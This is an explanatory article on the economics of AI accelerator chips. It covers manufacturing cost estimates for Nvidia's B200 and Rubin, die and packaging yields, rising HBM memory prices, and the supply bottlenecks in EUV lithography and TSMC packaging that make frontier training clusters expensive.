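# The economics of AI accelerator hardware: what the chips cost, why they are hard to make, and why frontier training clusters are so expensive

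## What an AI accelerator is and why its cost must be estimated

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Companies install accelerators in data centres by the thousand to train models and to run the finished models for users. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, its internal numbers. The best-known accelerators are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American firm Nvidia. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. AMD and Huawei sell competing products, but *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, estimates Nvidia's market share at between 80 and 95%. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They rate a chip by its FLOP per second and a training run by its total FLOP.

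The cost of this hardware affects who can build the most capable ("frontier") models and whether anyone could build one unnoticed. The makers do not publish their unit costs or most of their prices, so nearly every dollar figure in public discussion is an estimate.

### From silicon to data centre

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit onto it and charges by the wafer, regardless of how many copies work. Each copy is called a die once it is cut from the wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the dies for nearly all leading accelerators and, by IAPS's estimate, about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips (chips that calculate rather than store data). TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns.

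Nvidia designs its circuits but owns no chip factory and hires other companies for every stage of manufacture. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its suppliers of wafers. Google relies on an intermediary, the chip designer Broadcom, which turns Google's architecture into a physical layout, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished TPUs to Google.

Some dies come out with defects, and the share that works is called the yield. If only half the dies on a wafer work, each good one costs twice as much as it would if they all worked. Yield matters a great deal for accelerators because their dies are huge, and a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation launched in 2024, uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. This two-die design has confused public counts of accelerators. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive,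 Jensen Huang, said six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped, but the research institute Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies, so the number of accelerators was three million.

The package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The stacks sit right beside the processor dies because arithmetic units can only work as fast as numbers reach them. A training step fetches an enormous quantity of numbers and does fairly little with each, so a processor with distant memory would be idle much of the time. Placing the stacks a few millimetres away leaves room for thousands of very short wires, far more than a circuit board could hold. The B200 has 192 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in Nvidia's earlier H100.

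Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the dies and the memory. TSMC's process for it is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats it as a separate bottleneck alongside logic wafers and HBM. Packaging also has a yield, and a finished package that fails its test costs more than a bad die because the good dies and memory stacks inside it are lost too.

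The package then goes onto a board with power-delivery parts. A server combines several accelerators, typically four to eight, with ordinary processors (CPUs), cooling and network connections. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble and sell many of these servers. A rack is a cabinet of linked accelerators sold as one machine. In Nvidia's current range, customers mostly buy racks instead of separate servers. The company's NVL72 racks hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron do the final assembly. According to the journalist Luke James, Huang has said that one rack of the new Vera Rubin generation contains nearly 2 million parts and involves around 150 Taiwanese partner companies.

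A cluster is a group of many racks networked to work on one training run. The site that houses it also includes the building, the electrical supply and the cooling. A current rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so 8,000 of them need roughly a gigawatt, comparable to the output of a large power station. The owner of such a site is usually a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta), a specialised cloud company like CoreWeave, or an AI developer building for itself.

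### Why training needs thousands of linked chips

One accelerator can't train a frontier model because it has too little memory and would take far too long. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 GB, which would fill the memory of eleven B200s, and training also needs memory for its working data. Frontier runs last several months on up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). A run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years.

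So engineers split the work in several ways at once. They give copies of the model to different groups of chips and feed each copy different data. They also divide single matrix multiplications among neighbouring chips and put successive layers of the model on successive machines. All these methods require the chips to exchange results constantly. For example, copies that train on different data have to combine their updates at every step, or they become different models.

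A simple formula from the Belgian research centre IMEC, which van Berkel reproduces, gives the time as

$$T = 2L\log N + \frac{2K(N-1)}{NB} + \frac{\gamma}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips or machines, $L$ the delay of the network, $K$ the volume of data to exchange, $B$ the network's bandwidth and $\gamma$ the amount of computation. The last term is the arithmetic, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The middle term is the exchange of data, and it doesn't shrink. It climbs towards $2K/B$ and stays there. (The first term hardly matters in training.) Beyond some size, then, extra chips save very little time unless the links between them get faster. In IMEC's breakdown for GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters from 2020, communication took between 20% and 50% of training time, depending on the generation of GPU. The model is crude, since engineers overlap exchange with arithmetic where they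 can, but it explains why buyers pay for elaborate networks. An accelerator that is waiting for data cost just as much as one that is working.

It also explains why it has become so hard to say where "the chip" ends. When Nvidia (2026) presented its Vera Rubin platform, it described the data centre, not the single server, as the unit of compute, with processors, network, power delivery and cooling designed together.

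### Four sums of money

People quote at least four different quantities as "the cost" of AI hardware, and they can differ by factors of five or twenty.

An AI chip costs much less to make than it sells for. Analysts estimate the manufacturing cost with a bill of materials, which adds up the cost of parts and assembly but leaves out research, overheads and profit. Epoch AI estimates about $6,400 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has put the selling price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia also has to pay for chip design and software out of the difference, so not all of it is profit.

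A bill of materials depends on who is buying the parts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, which counts each GPU at about $55,000. That $55,000 must be what the rack's builder or buyer pays for the GPU, not what the GPU costs to manufacture, so the estimate counts Nvidia's selling price as a cost.

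Gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods sold, connects cost and price. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. At that margin, goods with a direct cost of $100 sell for $400. A 75% margin is different from a 75% mark-up, which would give a price of $175.

Capital cost is the cost of buying a cluster's hardware and building its site. Amortised cost is the part of that sum charged to one training run or one year of use, because the machines go on to do other work. Accelerators last perhaps three to six years, so a three-month run uses up between a twelfth and a twenty-fourth of their life. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates a hardware acquisition cost of $800 million, excluding the site, and an amortised cost of $40 million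 for the run, including energy. Frontier clusters have grown a great deal since then, but the gap between the two figures remains because it comes from the accounting.

The relevant figure depends on the question. Someone who wants to own the cluster that trained GPT-4 needs the $800 million up front. A developer who rents one for a few months needs closer to the $40 million, plus the owner's profit, and must find an owner willing to rent it out. An argument about who can afford frontier AI may therefore be off by a factor of twenty if it uses the wrong figure, even if both figures are correct.

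Clusters of different chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express their total computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder, reporting the release in January 2026, put that hardware's power demand at over 10 gigawatts. The unit ignores memory and networking. It also relies on rated speed, which can vary with the surrounding system. For example, Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's combined CPU-and-GPU systems are rated about 10% faster than the same GPUs sold alone.

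### Why the figures are estimates

Large buyers negotiate prices in confidential contracts. Memory makers do the same with Nvidia, so even the inputs lack a public price. Epoch AI notes in its B200 model that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) varies with the volume and length of each contract. Nvidia may have last given a launch price for a flagship product in 2020, when it priced an eight-GPU server at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU.

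A second obstacle is that accelerators are seldom sold as bare chips. Nvidia typically delivers its data-centre products as racks, subsystems or modules. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang qualified his figure of $30,000 to $40,000 soon after giving it, saying that prices would vary because Nvidia would not be selling just the chip. To estimate a chip price from a rack price, an analyst has to decide how much of the total to attribute to the CPUs, cables and cooling. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their accelerators and rented out time on them, so there is no rack price to start from. Epoch AI therefore uses a modelled figure for what each company pays its manufacturing partners.

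The remaining evidence is indirect. Cost models add up the costs of a chip's parts, using ranges rather than observed values for inputs such as die yield. Production data track wafers, packages and memory stacks, but a given share of wafers may not correspond to the same share of chips or money. Company accounts are the most reliable figures available because they are audited, but they combine products. Nvidia's "Compute" revenue, for example, includes GPUs, CPUs, software and cloud rental. Price records come mostly from the press and analysts, who often don't say whether a figure covers a chip or a server, or how large the buyer was. Site records such as permits and satellite images show buildings and power equipment, but their contents must be inferred. Ownership counts don't establish who uses the chips, because owners can rent them out, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points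 out that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. Court files contain unusually specific allegations about diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a buyer who may not lawfully receive them, but they cover only schemes that investigators found. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the likely total above the documented one.

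### Two claims that rest on these costs

People who propose rules for frontier AI often start from the hardware, and they lean on two claims about it.

One claim is that cost concentrates frontier compute in a few firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists on how states might check each other's AI development, lists concentration among the reasons to focus on computing power, because a checking system would need the consent of relatively few players. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told the news site Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own data centres that can supply a frontier model. They said splitting the work among many small sites would not change this, because building those is also beyond most budgets. The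 claim has two parts, that ownership is concentrated and that cost is the reason. Ownership might instead be concentrated because chips were scarce and the makers chose whom to supply.

The other claim is that cost and bulk make secret acquisition infeasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a milder version of this claim, that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they are physical. Huang went further in May 2025, when a Bloomberg reporter asked him about chips reaching China in breach of American export controls. According to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025), he said there was no evidence of diversion and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be carrying one off "in your pocket or your backpack". US senators quoted those words in a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department.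 The Senate Banking Committee published the letter after prosecutors had charged three men with smuggling AI chips into China.

Huang was talking about getting hardware across a border, while the scientists had in mind a working cluster, with thousands of accelerators drawing power in one place. Hiding a shipment is a different problem from hiding a cluster, so evidence about one may settle little about the other.

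## Cost models: what one chip costs to make

The most open cost model of an accelerator is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. It lists nearly every input, so anyone can redo the sum by hand and see which inputs most affect the total.

### The parts of a B200

TechInsights (2025), a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that the B200 package contains two processor dies, made on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and eight stacks of memory. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer of these 800 mm² dies.

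A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if none of it went to waste. But the dies are rectangles and the wafer is round, so many positions along the rim are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $d$ is the diameter of the wafer and $A$ the area of a die. Here it gives 88 minus 24, or about 65. Each die therefore costs about $260, whether it works or not. Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of them work, most likely 60%. At 60%, the wafer holds 39 good dies at $436 each, and the two in a B200 cost about $870.

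Memory costs more than three times as much. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15, so the B200's 192 GB cost about $2,900.

Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS packaging costs about $1,100 for each B200. TSMC doesn't publish a price for a CoWoS package, so Epoch AI starts from TSMC's revenue. It estimates how much of that revenue comes from advanced packaging and attributes 70–85% of that amount to CoWoS. It then assigns Nvidia a share based on the 63–70% of CoWoS capacity that Nvidia reportedly uses. Capacity is measured in wafers, and Nvidia's wafers probably cost more than average because its packages are large and complex, so Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's share by a factor between 1.0 and 1.3. Finally, it divides the result among 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units, allowing for a 25–40% higher packaging cost on Blackwell Ultra (the B300, a later version with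 more memory).

A bottom-up calculation gives a rough check on this estimate. In its later dataset on chip components, Epoch AI prices a wafer of Blackwell's type of packaging at $17,000 and counts how many packages fit on it. Two 800 mm² dies and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm cover about 2,570 mm². By the formula above, about fourteen such packages fit on a wafer, so each costs about $1,200 before any losses. The two estimates agree fairly well, although both depend on analysts' reports about TSMC.

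About $500 of Epoch AI's total remains for the circuit board, the power-delivery parts, and final assembly and testing. The last item is the cost of packages that fail, which adds about $940 to each good package if 20% fail.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two working dies | 2 × $17,000 ÷ 65 ÷ 0.6 | $870 |
| Memory | 192 GB × $15 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue, per unit | $1,100 |
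| Failed packages | ($870 + $2,900) ÷ 0.8 − $3,770 | $940 |
| Other parts | remainder | $500 |
| Total | | $6,310 |

The processor dies do all the calculating, yet they make up less than 15% of the cost.

### Why a failed package is expensive

A chip factory tests its dies before packaging them, so a faulty die normally costs only its share of the wafer. A packaging fault can cost far more, because packaging attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to a common base through thousands of microscopic joints, and the parts cannot be removed in usable condition. TechInsights found that each of the B200's eight stacks holds eight memory dies and a controller die. One bad connection can therefore ruin two good processor dies, 64 good memory dies and eight controllers.

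Epoch AI accounts for this by dividing the cost of the dies and memory by the packaging yield $y$:

$$C = \frac{C_{\text{dies}} + C_{\text{memory}}}{y} + C_{\text{packaging}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

At a yield of 80%, TSMC has to start five packages to get four that work. The contents of the failed package cost $3,770, which adds about $940 to the cost of each of the four good ones. The costs of packaging and the remaining parts are not divided by the yield, because Epoch AI's packaging cost per good package already includes the failures, and the remaining parts are added only after the package has passed its test.

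A 2% failure rate for each part is enough to lose nearly 20% of packages. If the two processor dies and eight memory stacks each have a 98% chance of being attached correctly, all ten are attached correctly only 82% of the time.

The B200's cost is hard to estimate because its packaging was new. TechInsights describes it as the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's packaging process that connects the dies through small silicon bridges. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older version, CoWoS-S, at 95–99%. CoWoS-L yields started lower, but a change to one of the masks (the stencils that factories use to print circuits) fixed the worst problems by late 2024. Epoch AI uses a range of 65% to 95% for the B200. The hand calculation gives $7,400 per chip at 65% yield and $5,800 at 90%, so an early B200 probably cost Nvidia noticeably more than a late one.

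### Why designers split their dies

Bigger dies have lower yields, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that defects fall at random on the wafer with an average density of $D$ per square centimetre. A die of area $A$ then has $AD$ defects on average, and its chance of having none is

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

A yield of 60% for an 8 cm² die implies a density of about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, a 4 cm² die has a yield of about 77%. The larger die works only if both of its halves do, so its yield is 0.77 times 0.77, or about 0.6. If the halves are separate dies, a defect in one no longer ruins the other.

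Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer's edge. By the earlier approximation, a wafer holds about 143 dies of 4 cm², of which 111 work. Those make 55 pairs, compared with 39 good dies of 8 cm². The cost of 8 cm² of working silicon falls from $436 to about $307.

For the B200 there was a more pressing reason to split. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* gives about 800 mm² as the largest area that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. Nvidia wanted twice that, so it needed two dies. (A single die of 16 cm² would have a yield of 36% by the formula, if anyone could print it.)

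Using four dies of 4 cm² instead of two larger ones would save about $260 per B200. But TSMC would have to attach two more dies in a package that already contains $3,500 of dies and memory, and the saving would disappear if the packaging yield fell from 80% to a little under 75%. The extra connections between dies would also take up space and power.

The formula underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number scattered at random. Chip companies also sell dies with some faulty cores switched off, and those count as working. The formula is still a reasonable rough guide. Epoch AI gives a typical yield of 50–85% for advanced processes, falling with area, and the formula gives 85% for a die of about 2.5 cm² at 0.064 defects per cm².

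### From ranges to a single figure

Epoch AI estimates the cost with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. The values for die yield and memory price come from triangular distributions, in which probability peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to either end of the range.

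The average is about $6,400, with a range of about $5,700 to $7,300. It is slightly above the hand-calculated sum because the input ranges extend further toward higher costs. Die yield can be 20 points below its most likely value but only 10 points above it, and memory can cost $2 more than its most likely price but only $1 less.

Packaging yield is the largest source of uncertainty in the hand sum. Moving it across its full range, with everything else fixed, changes the total by about $1,800. Epoch AI's own range for the cost of failed packages is also wide, at $420 to $1,700. Die yield and memory price each change the total by about $700. Wafer price matters little, since an extra $2,000 per wafer adds only about $130 per chip.

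Memory price may be a weak input too, because some reported prices lie outside Epoch AI's range. TrendForce, a memory-market research company, carried a report that SK Hynix had charged in the mid-$300s for a twelve-die stack of HBM3E, the memory generation used in the B200. TechInsights identified SK Hynix as the memory supplier in the B200. Such a stack holds 36 GB, so the price is about $10 per gigabyte. At that price, the hand sum falls to about $5,100.

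Other evidence favours Epoch AI's price. At the prices it assumes, the memory in the 2025 output of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accounts for about 90% of worldwide spending on HBM. TrendForce's separate estimates for the same companies add up to 95%. At $10 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's figure would be nearer 60%. Shorter stacks like those in the B200 cost more per gigabyte, which may explain part of the discrepancy. That premium is probably too small to explain all of it, so either the reported price is unrepresentative or Epoch AI's count of chips is too low.

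### Checks against other estimates

The best test of Epoch AI's method is Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 stock after the American government restricted exports of the chip in April 2025. The H20 is a cut-down chip of the Hopper generation (the one before Blackwell) that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. Companies record stock at what it cost to make, so dividing $1.9 billion by the cost of one H20 should give the number of chips written down. Epoch AI's cost estimate gives 600,000 to 700,000, which matches independent reports of how many H20s Nvidia was left with. The implied cost is about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip.

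This is reassuring because the $1.9 billion comes from Nvidia's accounts and doesn't depend on assumptions about yield. But the H20 has one processor die and the mature type of packaging, so its write-down can't confirm the B200's packaging yield, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

Epoch AI also estimates that the H200, a Hopper chip with 141 GB of memory, costs $3,480 to make. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory costs about $2,100. The single die costs perhaps $440, which leaves about $900 for packaging, failed packages and other parts. These cost about $2,600 in the B200, so they account for more than half of the increase from one generation to the next, although memory is still the largest item.

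Estimates of this kind go back at least to August 2023, when the investment bank Raymond James put the cost of an H100 at $3,320. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023) cautioned that it was unclear whether the figure covered anything beyond manufacturing. The figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for the H200, which uses the same processor but has 61 GB more memory. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra memory alone should make the H200 about $900 more expensive to produce, but the two estimates differ by only $160. They support the claim that a Hopper chip cost a few thousand dollars to make, but they are too imprecise to show how the cost changed between the H100 and the H200.

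### What the $6,400 leaves out

Like any bill of materials, Epoch AI's leaves out research and development. It also covers only the chip module, not the server, the network or the data centre. Some of the excluded costs, such as designing Blackwell, are large but don't rise with each extra chip Nvidia sells.

On the other hand, the estimate includes other companies' profits. The $17,000 per wafer is TSMC's price, and the $15 per gigabyte is what the memory makers charge. TrendForce reported that SK Hynix's production costs rose roughly 30% with HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, while its price rose more than 50%. An increase in Nvidia's costs may therefore just mean that more of the money from AI chips is going to its suppliers.

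The parts for 100,000 B200s would cost about $640 million, based on Epoch AI's figure. No newcomer could assemble a cluster for that amount, because the figure assumes a finished design and Nvidia's contracts and order volumes. A smaller customer would pay more for the same wafers and memory, if the suppliers accepted the order.

### How memory came to dominate

Epoch AI has applied the same method to all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It estimates that the four companies' total spending on components for these chips grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounts for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

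| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets show how far each share moves if only that component's cost is uncertain. Memory's ranges for the two periods don't overlap. Epoch AI also calculates wider ranges by putting memory at one end of its cost range and every other component at the opposite end. Memory's share is then 42–62% in early 2024 and 54–73% in late 2025, which overlap. But the finding that memory's share rose would be wrong only if the errors ran in opposite directions in the two periods. If Epoch AI overestimates memory's cost in both, both shares are too high and the rise remains.

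The fall in packaging's share is less certain, since its ranges overlap even in the narrow version. Spending on packaging more than doubled, from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, but spending on memory grew faster.

Memory's share of the cost grew mainly because each chip contained more of it, and it could have grown even without a rise in the price per gigabyte. An H100 has 80 GB, a B200 has 192 GB and a B300 has 288 GB. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025.

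The 63% is higher than memory's share of the B200's cost, which is a little under half. Much of the difference comes from how the two sources count memory lost in failed packages. The B200 model lists it separately, while the later dataset includes it in spending on memory. Including it raises the B200's memory cost from $2,900 to about $3,600, or 57% of the hand-summed total.

### What happens when memory prices rise

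Since then, the price per gigabyte has started to rise sharply as well. Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) in the same factories, so the two compete for capacity. The makers usually fix HBM prices a year ahead. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025) reports that early prices for 2026 were significantly lower. Then ordinary memory became scarce. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of standard server memory was bringing in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. This gave the makers good reason to demand much higher prices for their HBM in 2027.

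In June 2026 the research firm Bernstein put the price of HBM4 at about $16.6 per gigabyte and forecast about $53 for 2027, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, carries 288 GB of HBM4, which costs about $4,800 at the lower price and $15,300 at the higher one. The higher figure is more than twice what an entire B200 costs to make.

Later evidence points to a large increase, but a smaller one than Bernstein's. In November 2026 TrendForce forecast that HBM4 would cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, at eight gigabits to the gigabyte. Contract prices are known only from reports of the negotiations. An analyst at the Korean broker Eugene put Samsung's HBM4 contracts at between about $4 and the high $4s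 per gigabit, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. The same article gives the low $3s for some of SK Hynix's supply, and stresses that neither company has confirmed these figures. At Samsung's reported prices, Rubin's memory would cost roughly $9,200 to $11,300 per chip.

The table applies each price to the hand calculation for the B200, with 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB and everything else unchanged. The last column isolates the effect of memory and is not an estimate for Rubin, which has different dies and packaging.

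| HBM4 price | Per GB | Cost of 288 GB | Total with the B200's other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, mid-2026 | $16.6 | $4,800 | $8,700 |
| TrendForce, 2027, low end | $24 | $6,900 | $11,300 |
| TrendForce, 2027, high end | $44 | $12,700 | $18,500 |
| Bernstein, 2027 | $53 | $15,300 | $21,800 |

The total cost rises faster than the memory bill because each failed package wastes memory that is now more expensive. If a fifth of packages fail, the loss per good chip is about $1,400 at the first memory price and $4,000 at the last. Packaging yield, the most uncertain input in the model, therefore matters more as memory prices rise.

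Samsung and SK Hynix both said in late October 2026 that they had settled their HBM prices for 2027. Neither disclosed the increase, according to 이's *삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인…AMD "인상분 고객과 나눠 부담* (2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company was arranging to share higher component costs with its customers. But memory prices could start falling by the middle of 2027, according to a BNP Paribas analysis reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026). Nvidia would benefit from lower prices only to the extent its contracts allowed.

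Chip designers can also respond by using less memory. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia is considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra, a planned larger version of Rubin. Shorter stacks cost more per gigabit because every stack needs a base die to handle its signals, and the cost of that die is spread over less memory. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate that an eight-die stack will cost 10–20% more per gigabit than a twelve-die stack in 2027. At those prices, cutting the memory by a third would cut the memory bill by only 20–27%.

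### Estimates for Rubin

No public cost model for Rubin is as open as the one for the B200. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, has a component-by-component bill of materials for the Rubin rack, but only paying customers can see it.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives an unattributed estimate of $38,902 for a board with two Rubin GPUs and one CPU. It puts the HBM4 at $4,943 per GPU, or about $17 per gigabyte, close to Bernstein's mid-2026 price. But the board's memory total of $24,297 equals the CPU's memory plus the HBM4 of only one GPU. Either the total leaves out nearly $5,000 of memory or the "per GPU" figure covers both GPUs.

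The brokerage GF Securities estimates a bill of materials of $2.1 million for a whole Vera Rubin system, with memory making up around 29%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026). Memory would therefore cost about $610,000. Digital Citizen's figures imply at least $875,000 for the 36 boards in a rack, even with the apparent omission. Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million for the same kind of rack is the cost to a buyer, so it isn't comparable.

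None of these figures isolates the manufacturing cost of one Rubin GPU. The memory is the part outsiders can price best, and at TrendForce's forecast prices for 2027, it alone would cost more than a complete B200.

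## Production data: why output is hard to raise

Nvidia often can't buy all the wafers, memory and packaging it wants, although Epoch AI's $6,400 estimate for a B200 assumes that it can. Epoch AI judges that all three have been in short supply since 2023. More money doesn't end these shortages quickly, because making each one takes difficult work in expensive factories that very few companies know how to run.

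### Printing the processor dies

A chip factory builds a die out of dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film through a mask, and washes part of the film away. It then etches the bare areas or deposits material on them. The finest lines need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation of machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second.

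In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML, the only company that builds these machines, says that most of the standard EUV machines it sold in 2025 were a model that can expose 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one. The newer model's price is correspondingly higher. A wafer goes through the machine once for each layer that needs EUV. If a design needs 20 exposures, a machine that never stops can finish 11 wafers an hour, or about 96,000 a year.

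Chipmakers face a long queue for EUV machines. According to the newsletter chippub, ASML had €11.6 billion in EUV sales in 2025 and ended the year with €25.5 billion in undelivered EUV orders, more than two years of sales at that rate. ASML (2026) said in January that its customers had markedly raised their medium-term capacity plans, mainly because they had become more confident that demand for AI would last.

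A leading-edge wafer usually spends three months or more in the factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that testing and cutting take another one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests about eight more. Even with every machine in place, an extra wafer started today would take about half a year to become finished accelerators.

### What a new factory costs

If the machines are not in place, the wait is much longer. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and repeated that there were "no shortcuts" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). For a company that must also develop the manufacturing process, Wei put the total time to develop it, build capacity and reach high volume at five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor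 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

In July, Wei announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which he said would probably mean four or more additional factories. He confirmed to an analyst that this count included packaging plants. TSMC doesn't publish the price of a single factory, but these figures imply an average of up to $25 billion, nearly half of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on accelerator components in 2025.

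TSMC raised its 2026 budget for buildings and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Between 70% and 80% of the budget goes to advanced manufacturing processes. But chip production starts long after a building is finished. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona factory by April 2026, and Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start of high-volume production there.

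### Stacking the memory

An HBM stack is made from ordinary memory dies. The maker etches thousands of vertical holes through each die and fills them with copper so that signals can pass between the dies. It grinds the dies thinner than a human hair and bonds them in a stack on a base die. Dies this thin bend and crack easily, and heat from the middle of the stack has to escape through the dies above and below.

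Taller stacks are harder to make, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If the maker adds each die successfully 99% of the time, 92% of eight-die stacks work, but only 89% of twelve-die stacks and 85% of sixteen-die stacks.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities. A chip designer has to test and approve each maker's stacks before using them. Epoch AI lists changes in these approval dates as one reason HBM sales have grown unevenly.

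Memory also competes with processors for some inputs. Wei said that HBM base dies use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's Rubin also needs. SK Hynix and TSMC both buy EUV machines from ASML. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its EUV machines and for whole production lines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

### Joining everything in one package

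In TSMC's CoWoS process, the factory attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to an interposer, a thin layer that contains the wiring between them. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a stiff base that carries power and signals between the interposer and the circuit board. The factory has to align thousands of contacts to within micrometres and then heat the assembly to join them. Silicon shrinks less than the substrate as the package cools, so the package bends. A larger package bends more, and the joints near its corners are the most likely to break.

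Packages keep getting larger. Engineers measure interposers in reticles, and one reticle is the area a lithography machine can print at once, about 800 mm². *台積電法說四大焦點* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC already produces 5.5-reticle interposers and plans a 14-reticle one for 2028, with room for up to 20 memory stacks.

As packages get larger, fewer accelerators can be made from each packaging wafer. About fourteen packages of the B200's size fit on a wafer. The formula behind that estimate gives about six interposers of 5.5 reticles. At 14 reticles, only three or four would fit. TSMC could double its output of packaging wafers over the next few years and still produce fewer accelerators, although each would be more powerful. The company is developing a version of the process that uses rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges, but Wei said in April that production was a couple of years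 away.

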